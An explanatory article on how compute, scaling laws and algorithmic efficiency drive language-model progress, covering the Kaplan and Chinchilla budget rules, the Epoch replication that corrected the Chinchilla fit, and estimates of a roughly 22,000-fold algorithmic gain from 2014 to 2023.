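# Scaling laws, algorithmic efficiency and access to compute: what drives AI progress, and whether it carries over to quantum experiments

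## What scaling laws, algorithmic efficiency and access to compute mean

Most AI systems in wide use today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network on data. Over the past decade, these systems have improved because developers have trained them with more computation, or "compute", and because researchers have found better methods and data that achieve more with the same compute. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a network's error falls as its training compute, size or data grows. Researchers usually call the improvement in methods and data algorithmic progress, and they usually measure it by how much the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen.

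The effects of more compute and better methods are hard to separate, because some methods may help only developers who already have a lot of compute, and finding new methods takes compute too. If that dependence is strong, the organisations with the most chips will also learn fastest and have the strongest models, but a small group with good ideas can keep up if it is weak. Physicists who train neural networks on quantum systems face a similar question, though they can run short of measurements before they run short of compute.

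### Counting the compute in a training run

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage. The training program compares the prediction with the actual token and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. The arithmetic is counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

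Training compute is the total number of FLOPs in the whole run. It is a count and not a rate per second, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, take care to point out; chip makers also advertise speed in "FLOPS", operations per second, and the two are easy to mix up. For language models there is a shortcut, which goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

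$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The factor of six is the number of FLOPs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds another 4.

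Take GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters and its training run covered 300 billion tokens, according to the table of models in Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. So

$$C \approx 6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOPs.}$$

The formula is approximate. Kaplan and colleagues left out the arithmetic that grows with the length of the passage a model reads at once, which is a small share of the total in large models. They also left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. That table can be a large part of a small model. Consistent with this, *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that 6 FLOPs per parameter per token works well for larger models and less well for small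 ones. $D$ counts a token each time the run uses it, so a text that the model goes through twice counts twice.

One can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the speed they reached. The European Commission (2025) lists both methods in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. The total matters legally because one condition for calling a model "general-purpose" is that its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOPs, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. GPT-3's training took about three times that many. One of the Commission's worked examples, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs to train. That comes to about 490 trillion operations per second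 for each chip. At the same speed, GPT-3's training would take about 180,000 chip-hours, or a bit more than a week on 1,000 chips.

### Loss, its floor and the shape of a scaling law

Loss is the score that training is meant to lower. To measure it on text the model has not seen, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then average over the text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.7 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 15.

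No model can get the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable, since many different words could sensibly follow "she opened the". Hoffmann and colleagues identify the floor with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain even for an ideal predictor. The floor depends on the text. When *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fitted the same formula to two collections of web pages, the floor was 1.84 for FineWeb and 1.69 for the more heavily filtered FineWeb-Edu. The floor also depends on the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so two losses are comparable only if they come from the same text, tokenized in the same way. Training can reduce only the part of the loss above the floor, called the reducible loss.

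In its simplest form a scaling law for compute is

$$L = E + a\,C^{-p}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $E$ the floor, and $a\,C^{-p}$ the reducible loss. The constant $a$ sets how high the curve starts, and the scaling exponent $p$ sets how fast it comes down. The formula presupposes that the developer divides the budget sensibly between model size and data, which turned out to be a research problem of its own.

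Suppose the floor is 1.7 and a model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOPs has a loss of 2.7, so its reducible loss is 1.0. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-p}$. The reducible loss therefore falls by 11 per cent to 0.89 if $p = 0.05$, and by 21 per cent to 0.79 if $p = 0.10$.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss if $p = 0.05$ | Loss if $p = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 2.70 | 2.70 |
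| $10^{23}$ | 2.59 | 2.49 |
| $10^{24}$ | 2.49 | 2.33 |

Increasing compute a hundredfold when $p = 0.05$ reduces the reducible loss by the same factor as increasing it tenfold when $p = 0.10$. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{1/p}$ times the compute, which is about 1,000 times for $p = 0.10$ and about a million times for $p = 0.05$.

These are realistic values. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.05, but they fitted a pure power law with no floor. Fits that subtract a floor first tend to give steeper curves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists such fits for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with exponents from about 0.09 to 0.15. Two exponents are therefore comparable only if both fits treat the floor in the same way.

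A scaling law is a curve fitted to measured points, and nobody has derived the formula from first principles in a way that covers real language models. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is unclear why the loss follows a power law at all. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the most popular version, with separate terms for model size and data, lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than the alternatives. The curve can be very accurate within the range of the measured points, but using it beyond that range is extrapolation.

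### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain expresses any improvement in how a model is trained as an amount of compute. This makes improvements easier to judge and compare. Few readers would know whether a drop in loss from 2.70 to 2.60 is large, and scores on a mathematics test and a translation test have no common scale.

The definition comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which used it to compare techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. The definition works just as well for training methods. If a model trained with compute $C$ and a new technique outperforms one trained the old way with the same compute, the gain is $C'/C$, where $C'$ is the estimated compute the old way would have needed to reach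 the better performance.

Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the compute used. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that a better method in effect gives the developer a larger compute budget. With a gain of 3 and a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOPs, the effective compute is $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, which is how much a developer with the old method would have to use to get an equally good model. On the curve with $p = 0.10$ from the table, the loss drops from 2.70 to about 2.60, just as it would if the developer tripled the number of chips. The developer can instead use the gain to save compute, reaching the old loss of 2.70 with a third of the budget, about $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs.

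Davidson and colleagues warn against reading too much into a gain measured on one test. Giving a model a calculator may raise its arithmetic score as much as training it with five times the compute, but the extra compute would also have improved its performance on many other tasks. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, poses a different problem. The new model costs little for its quality only because someone else has already paid for the stronger one, and Ho notes that distillation does not by itself lead to capabilities beyond those of existing models.

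A single number such as "a gain of 3" describes a new method fully only if the gain is the same at every compute budget. On a plot of loss against compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis, the two methods' curves are then parallel, and the new one is the old one shifted left by a factor of 3. But the gain can also vary with compute. Suppose the old method has the exponent 0.05 in the table and the new one has 0.10. At $10^{22}$ FLOPs they tie, so the gain is 1. To reach a loss of 2.49, the old method takes $10^{24}$ FLOPs and the new one $10^{23}$, a gain of 10. To reach 2.33, the old method would take $10^{26}$ and the new one $10^{24}$, a gain of 100. Below $10^{22}$ the new method is worse, so a researcher who tried it only on small models would reject it. A gain that changes with the compute budget is called scale-dependent, and one that stays the same is called scale-invariant.

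Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, $f(C)$, defined so that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. This fixes the old method's budget, whereas Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's. The two definitions give the same gain when the curves are parallel, but not in the example just given, where the gain at $10^{24}$ FLOPs is 10 by the definition of Gundlach and colleagues and 100 by that of Davidson and colleagues. The gain can also be undefined if the old method levels off before it reaches the performance in question.

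### What compute is for, and what access to it means

The final training run produces the model a developer releases or puts to work, and $6ND$ estimates the compute for this run alone. According to Van Duijn and colleagues, a large run usually costs tens of millions of dollars and can take months. Developers can typically afford only one such run per model, as Hoffmann and colleagues observe, so they have to settle the design beforehand.

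Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how to design one. Academic work can be far smaller. The final experiments of Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. But Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. The only sure way to find out whether a change works at large scale is to run a larger trial.

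Inference is the work a finished model does to produce its answers. It needs only the forward pass, so a token costs about $2N$ FLOPs, compared with $6N$ in training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters that is trained on 276 billion tokens and then used for 200 billion tokens of inference. The total is $1.44 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, about a fifth of which is inference. That share grows as long as people keep using the model.

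"Access to compute" can mean different things for each of these uses. A company that owns its data centres can do all of them and can move chips between experiments and a final run. A company that rents chips can in principle do the same, if it has the money and finds a provider with enough connected chips free at the same time, but it pays by the hour, even for failed experiments. Many people have neither data centres nor large budgets and use a model that someone else has trained. Some send requests to the developer's servers and pay only for inference. Others download a model whose parameters the developer has published and run it on their own or rented chips.

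Anyone who has the parameters can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further for some purpose. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically require less than 1 per cent of the original training compute for fine-tuning. They quote an estimate of about 50 million dollars for the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, so 1 per cent would be half a million. Few organisations can train a frontier model (one of the most capable at its date) from scratch, but many can afford to build on a finished one, if the original developer has released what they need.

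### Three senses of learning faster

When people say that one method or laboratory learns faster than another, they may mean that it gets the same result with less compute, with less data or in less calendar time. Compute-equivalent gain measures only the saving in compute.

Getting the same result from less data is called sample efficiency, and it can take more compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens than smaller ones. But larger models use more compute per token. If a model with ten times the parameters needed a quarter of the tokens, it would be four times as sample-efficient but take two and a half times the compute. Whether the larger model is the better choice depends on whether data or compute is scarcer.

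The calendar time needed for training depends on more than the number of FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues mention Flash Attention, a way of organising one of the main calculations in a transformer, which shortens training without changing the number of FLOPs. A developer can also use more chips. If the 180,000 chip-hours for GPT-3 split perfectly, 1,000 chips would take about a week and 10,000 chips would take 18 hours. In practice the split is not perfect. Chips share the work by processing a large batch of text together before each change to the parameters. Above what Kaplan and colleagues call the critical batch size, a larger batch saves little time and uses more and more extra compute.

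Experiments are much easier to split across chips, because separate trials don't have to wait for one another. A laboratory with enough chips to run fifty trials at once gets all fifty results in the time a laboratory with fewer chips needs to get its first. Both use the same number of FLOPs per trial, so the first laboratory's lead would not show up in any measure of algorithmic efficiency.

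## Chinchilla: how to divide a training budget between model size and data

A developer with a fixed training budget must choose how large to make the model and how much text to train it on. Since $C \approx 6ND$, doubling the parameters halves the number of training tokens. If the model is too small, further training eventually improves it very little. If it is too large, the budget runs out while further training would still improve it a lot. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published a rule for the best balance in January 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, published a different rule in March 2022, and the difference between the two rules' recommendations grows with the budget.

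### Two experiments, two rules

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They concluded that, for a compute budget $C$, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.27}$. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. They reasoned that because larger models need less text to reach a given loss, the way to reach a low loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop well before it had finished improving.

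The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). By early 2022 most of the largest models had been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whether they had 175 billion parameters or 530 billion.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, and varied the model size within each. Plotting loss against size gives a U-shaped curve, and its lowest point is the best size for that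 budget. Third, they fitted a formula for the loss to all the final results.

| Study and method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |

All three methods imply that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should be about three times larger. The fixed-budget method gave nearly the same exponents on a different collection of web pages (0.50 for model size and 0.50 for data) and on computer code (0.53 and 0.47).

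DeepMind tested the new estimates at large scale by comparing a new model with its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The estimates put the best size for the same compute at between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0 per cent. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, the averages were 65.1 and 54.4 per cent. Chinchilla also costs about a quarter as much to run, because it has a quarter of the parameters.

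The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a slightly different tokenizer and a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the optimiser-related changes helped on their own. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, so more of the test material may have been in its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench, where they thought such overlap was less of a concern. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. But a smaller comparison at $10^{21}$ FLOPs supported the same conclusion, as a 2.8-billion-parameter model ended at a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model that the Kaplan rule called for.

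### Deriving the best split

The fitted formula makes it possible to calculate the best split exactly. It is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the floor, the second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to its limited training. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the researchers estimate from the data.

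With a budget $C$, the number of tokens is $D = C/(6N)$. Substituting this leaves the loss as a function of $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B \left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

The second term falls as $N$ grows and the third rises. At the minimum the derivative is zero, and multiplying it by $N$ gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In words, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens. If that were not so, the developer could do better by moving some compute from one to the other. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

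$$N = G \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{G} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

So the best model size and the best number of tokens are both powers of the budget. The reducible loss is too. At the optimum, the size term is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, which makes it proportional to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, and the data term shrinks at exactly the same rate. Hence

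$$L - E \propto C^{-p}, \qquad p = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

This is the scaling law for compute from the previous section, but its exponent now follows from the exponents for model size and data.

Hoffmann and colleagues published $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, so $p$ is about 0.154. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 30 per cent ($10^{-0.154} \approx 0.70$). Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

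### What the replication corrected

The fitted formula gave 0.46 in the table, against 0.49 and 0.50 for the other two methods, a small difference that adds up over several factors of ten in compute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI, traced it to mistakes in the fitting. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They left out five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest.

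The published constants fitted these points badly, and the published margins of error were far too narrow. Estimating the exponent that precisely would have taken about 600,000 training runs, but the team had done fewer than 500. One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. The paper also made the fit worse by rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone overstates the data term by about 13 per cent with 100 billion tokens.

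The corrected formula is

$$L(N, D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

"Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt" gives a compute exponent of 0.178, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34 per cent. It puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the constants published in the original Chinchilla paper implied about 70. Chinchilla itself was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, because its design followed the original paper's two sound methods.

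For a budget of $10^{22}$ FLOPs, the corrected constants give a $G$ of about 0.1196, so $N = 0.1196 \times (1.67 \times 10^{21})^{0.5126}$, or about 9 billion parameters. Dividing $C/6$ by $N$ gives about 184 billion tokens. The next table adds a budget a hundred times larger and the other two rules. It uses the version of the Kaplan rule that Gundlach and colleagues converted into FLOPs, and the published formula with unrounded constants.

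| Rule | $10^{22}$ FLOPs | $10^{24}$ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published formula | 6.3 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 52 billion parameters, 3.2 trillion tokens |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected formula | 9.0 billion parameters, 184 billion tokens | 96 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens |

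The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla data with the compute exponent held at 1/6 and got a best ratio of about 36. But loss changes little near the best ratio. By the corrected formula, a developer who trains with 36 tokens per parameter when 20 is best could have reached the same loss with about 3 per cent less compute. This may partly explain why *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's guidance held up under various perturbations to the original analysis.

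The ratio also depends on the quality of the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues mention work by the developer DeepSeek in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for better data.

### Why the Kaplan rule was off

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's team because of the learning rate, which sets how much training changes the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for all runs, regardless of their length. In 2024 two groups tested this explanation, and both found that it explains little of the difference.

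Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to the combination of using small models and leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. The embedding table grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the rest of the network grows roughly with the cube of the width. The table therefore makes up half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, but a negligible share in a very large model. As small models grow, their non-embedding parameters increase by a larger factor than their total parameters, so a researcher who counts only non-embedding parameters will overestimate how fast models should grow as the training budget increases.

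To check that this was enough, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, and counted parameters and compute in Kaplan's way. The exponent for model size was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left the embeddings out.

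Porian and colleagues went at it by experiment, with over 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first imitated Kaplan's set-up and then fixed one thing after another. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages:

| Set-up, with each change added to the ones above | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
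| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token, and Kaplan's team left it out of the compute count along with the embeddings. This omitted about 10 per cent of the compute in the largest models here and about 90 per cent in the smallest. The team also used the same warm-up for every model. Warm-up is the opening stretch of a run, when the learning rate climbs from near zero, and Kaplan's lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models should have finished training before that, so they had to be trained on extra text to get past the warm-up. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of data, which made the data requirement seem to grow slowly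 with scale. The batches were also too large for small models, which left some with only a few hundred steps.

The two papers differ on how much the counting matters. It explains nearly everything in Pearce and Song's analysis but less than half of the change in the table, partly because the papers start from different numbers. Kaplan's team measured a raw value of 0.88, then tried to correct for batch size and got 0.73. Pearce and Song explain the 0.73, whereas Porian and colleagues start close to 0.88.

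What I find most telling for the wider question would be easy to miss.

Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla exponents even though the largest budget in their experiments was about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, less than a twenty-thousandth of Gopher's. Unlike Kaplan's team, they knew which answer they were looking for. But finding the right rule evidently depended more on careful tuning and counting than on a huge budget.

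### What the better rule was worth

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute-equivalent gain by assuming the published Chinchilla formula is correct and working out how much compute the better split needs to match the loss of a model sized by the Kaplan rule. Their formula gives the gain for any budget. They used the rounded constants from the original paper, so the last column repeats the calculation with the corrected ones.

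| Budget of the model sized by the Kaplan rule (FLOPs) | Gain, published constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $10^{20}$ | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| $10^{24}$ | 18 | 7.7 |

At $10^{19}$ FLOPs both rules call for a model of about 260 million parameters, so there is nothing to gain. Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, which they take as the budget of a notable model in 2023. The largest runs used far more compute, and Gopher's budget was already more than 40 times as large.

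These gains are probably too high for the models developers actually built. The calculation assumes that everyone followed the Kaplan rule exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe used for many models is unknown. For Gopher's budget, the rule gives about 800 billion parameters, nearly three times Gopher's real size. Putting Gopher's actual 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens into the corrected formula gives a gain of about 2, which would still save about half the cost of a run that costs millions.

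At the chip speed worked out in the previous section, $10^{20}$ FLOPs takes about 57 hours on a single H100. A researcher with that much compute would have gained 10 or 20 per cent. A budget of $10^{24}$ FLOPs takes about 570,000 chip-hours. Anyone could read the paper for free, but only developers who trained at large scale could save much by applying it. Others benefited indirectly, because a smaller model of the same quality is cheaper to run.

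### Training past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but does not account for the cost of using the model afterwards. As van Duijn and colleagues explain in their 2026 textbook, developers now train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because smaller models are cheaper to use.

Under the corrected formula, a model half the optimal size needs about 2.5 times as many training tokens to reach the same loss, because the data term has to fall to offset the rise in the size term. Training takes only 26 per cent more compute, and the smaller model then uses half as much compute for every token it reads or writes. If the 96-billion-parameter model in the table above were halved, these savings would offset the extra training compute once the model had processed about 2.7 trillion tokens for users. The halved model would have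 trained on about 90 tokens per parameter.

Shrinking the model further quickly increases the compute needed. A model a quarter of the optimal size needs about 18 times the tokens and 4.5 times the training compute. Below about 15 per cent of the optimal size, no amount of text is enough, because the size term alone exceeds the whole reducible loss of the original model. These figures are rough because they apply the formula far outside the data it was fitted to. Researchers have begun to cover that range directly. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which compares three network designs, fits its scaling laws to models trained on 10 to 160 tokens per parameter.

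A shortage of text, by contrast, can favor a larger model. Each repeated pass through the same text teaches the model less, so *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) recommends spending the compute on a larger model and fewer passes. An earlier analysis, which took its base formula from the Chinchilla study, had recommended smaller models and more passes. When the 2026 paper refitted that formula to the earlier analysis's own runs, the two analyses agreed.

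### What the formula leaves out

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that the effects of model size and data are less separable than the formula assumes, and that the formula fits poorly when either quantity is very large or very small. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the two interact. On one set of runs, this cut the error in predicting larger models by about two thirds and the error for longer training by more than half, but it was hardly better for the runs farthest outside the fitted range. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also criticises the formula's fit. It replaced the formula with a neural network, trained on the Chinchilla data to predict loss, and got much the same best splits. So the advice on splitting a budget seems more reliable than the formula used to derive it.

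The advice is also risky to extrapolate. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly at their highest budgets than a power law predicts, and they warned that they might still be overestimating how large the biggest models should be. The formula covers only training on next-token prediction, not the reinforcement learning that developers now add afterwards.

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, which is what most users care about. The corrected formula gives losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla typically gives the right token a probability less than 3 per cent higher in relative terms. Nobody could have predicted from this difference that Chinchilla's MMLU average would be 7.6 points higher, or which subjects would improve. Chinchilla scored 67 per cent in conceptual physics, compared with Gopher's 49, but only 32 per cent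 in college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37. It also did worse than Gopher in econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios, and on four of the BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction. When the team had both models write 25,000 passages without a prompt, an automatic classifier rated the two sets about equally toxic.

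## The 22,000-fold estimate of algorithmic progress, 2012 to 2023

The Chinchilla rule was one of many improvements to language models in the 2010s and early 2020s. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates their combined effect from the test results of more than 200 models. It estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The estimated total reduction is a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023, starting in 2014 because the earliest model with training compute known to the researchers dates from that year. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, the Chinchilla rule was equivalent to 8 to 16 months of this progress.

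### Earlier measurements

Computer scientists had long measured algorithmic progress by running old and new programs side by side. Ho and colleagues describe a 2020 test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider of SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware, so better algorithms had improved performance about as much as better hardware had over those two decades.

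Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented popular open-source image-recognition networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. The required compute had fallen by a factor of 44, halving at least every 18 months. They found a much faster fall in machine translation, where a model from 2017 matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a halving about every six months.

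Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used published results instead of retraining models. They fitted a statistical model, based on scaling laws, to the accuracy of image classifiers, and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months. They attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the gains to better algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to more compute and 10 to 30 per cent to more data. Both then joined the team that applied the method to language models.

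### Adding time to the scaling law

The team gathered results for about 400 language models on three standard test texts, two from Wikipedia and one from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. For 231 of the models, they had the publication date, number of parameters, training data size and perplexity that the analysis needed. Perplexity expresses the loss $L$ as $e^L$, so a loss of 2.7 is a perplexity of about 15.

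They started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters and tokens with "effective" numbers that grow over time:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are the yearly growth rates. If $g_D$ is 0.7, for example, one training token for a model published this year is equivalent to about two for a model published last year. Since compute is about $6ND$, effective compute grows at the rate $g_N + g_D$ when real compute is fixed, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every $\ln 2/(g_N + g_D)$ years.

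The published fit gives $g_N$ of about 0.06 and $g_D$ of about 0.90. Their sum is 0.96, so the halving time is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The team repeated the fit on random resamples of the data and reported the median halving time, 8.4 months.

Only the sum of these two rates is reasonably stable. Neither rate differs significantly from zero on its own, and when one came out high in a resample, the other came out low. The data therefore do not support the precise split that the rates imply, in which nearly all the progress came from getting more out of each token. The formula also cannot separate better text from better use of the same text.

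The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by fitting each version to all the models but one and predicting the one left out. The version they preferred has no floor, because they could not estimate one from their data, and it has separate constants $A$ and $B$ for each test text. Its predictions accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the models left out.

### Two confidence intervals

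The March 2024 preprint gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, or 1.8- to 6.3-fold progress a year. The version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year gives a much wider interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5- to 64-fold a year, even though it is only a 90 per cent interval. Epoch AI explains that the team had updated the data. A bug in the original code made little difference. Epoch AI lists the same 1.5- to 64-fold range as a 95 per cent interval.

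The central estimate also depends on how training data is counted. The preferred fit uses the size of the dataset, regardless of how many times the model went through it. When Ho and colleagues counted repeated passes and dropped the models for which they didn't know the number of passes, the halving time fell to 3.5 months, or nearly 11-fold progress a year. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass for each, it was 9.1 months. They consider these results broadly consistent because the intervals overlap.

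Changes in how researchers test models may account for some of the measured progress. The team estimates that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent. Switching from whole words to fragments of words can lower it by about 30 per cent with no other change to the network, and many researchers made that switch at around the same time. Models also came to read longer passages, and the resulting reduction in loss may have been 10 to 60 per cent as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Reading longer passages is arguably progress in its own right, but the switch to word fragments makes scores harder to compare.

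### How firm is the figure of 22,000?

Small differences in the halving time compound into large ones over nine years. A halving every 8.4 months gives a total gain of about 7,400-fold, and a halving every 7.5 months gives about 22,000-fold. The team based its total on a pooled estimate from its ten best-fitting formulas, which had a median of 7.8 months. The ends of the preprint's 95 per cent interval would give total gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

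Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, between two models in the dataset. Ho and colleagues point out that this is to be expected, since researchers in 2014 were unlikely to have trained language models with enormous amounts of compute that later models could match with far less. But they also warn that the extrapolation assumes the gain is the same at every scale. If some newer methods help only large models, nobody could use them to match a large 2014 model with a 22,000th of its compute. The team also tried formulas in which the scaling exponents change over time, which would make the gain depend on scale. These predicted the left-out models almost as well as the preferred formula, so it remains unclear from the data whether the gain depends on scale.

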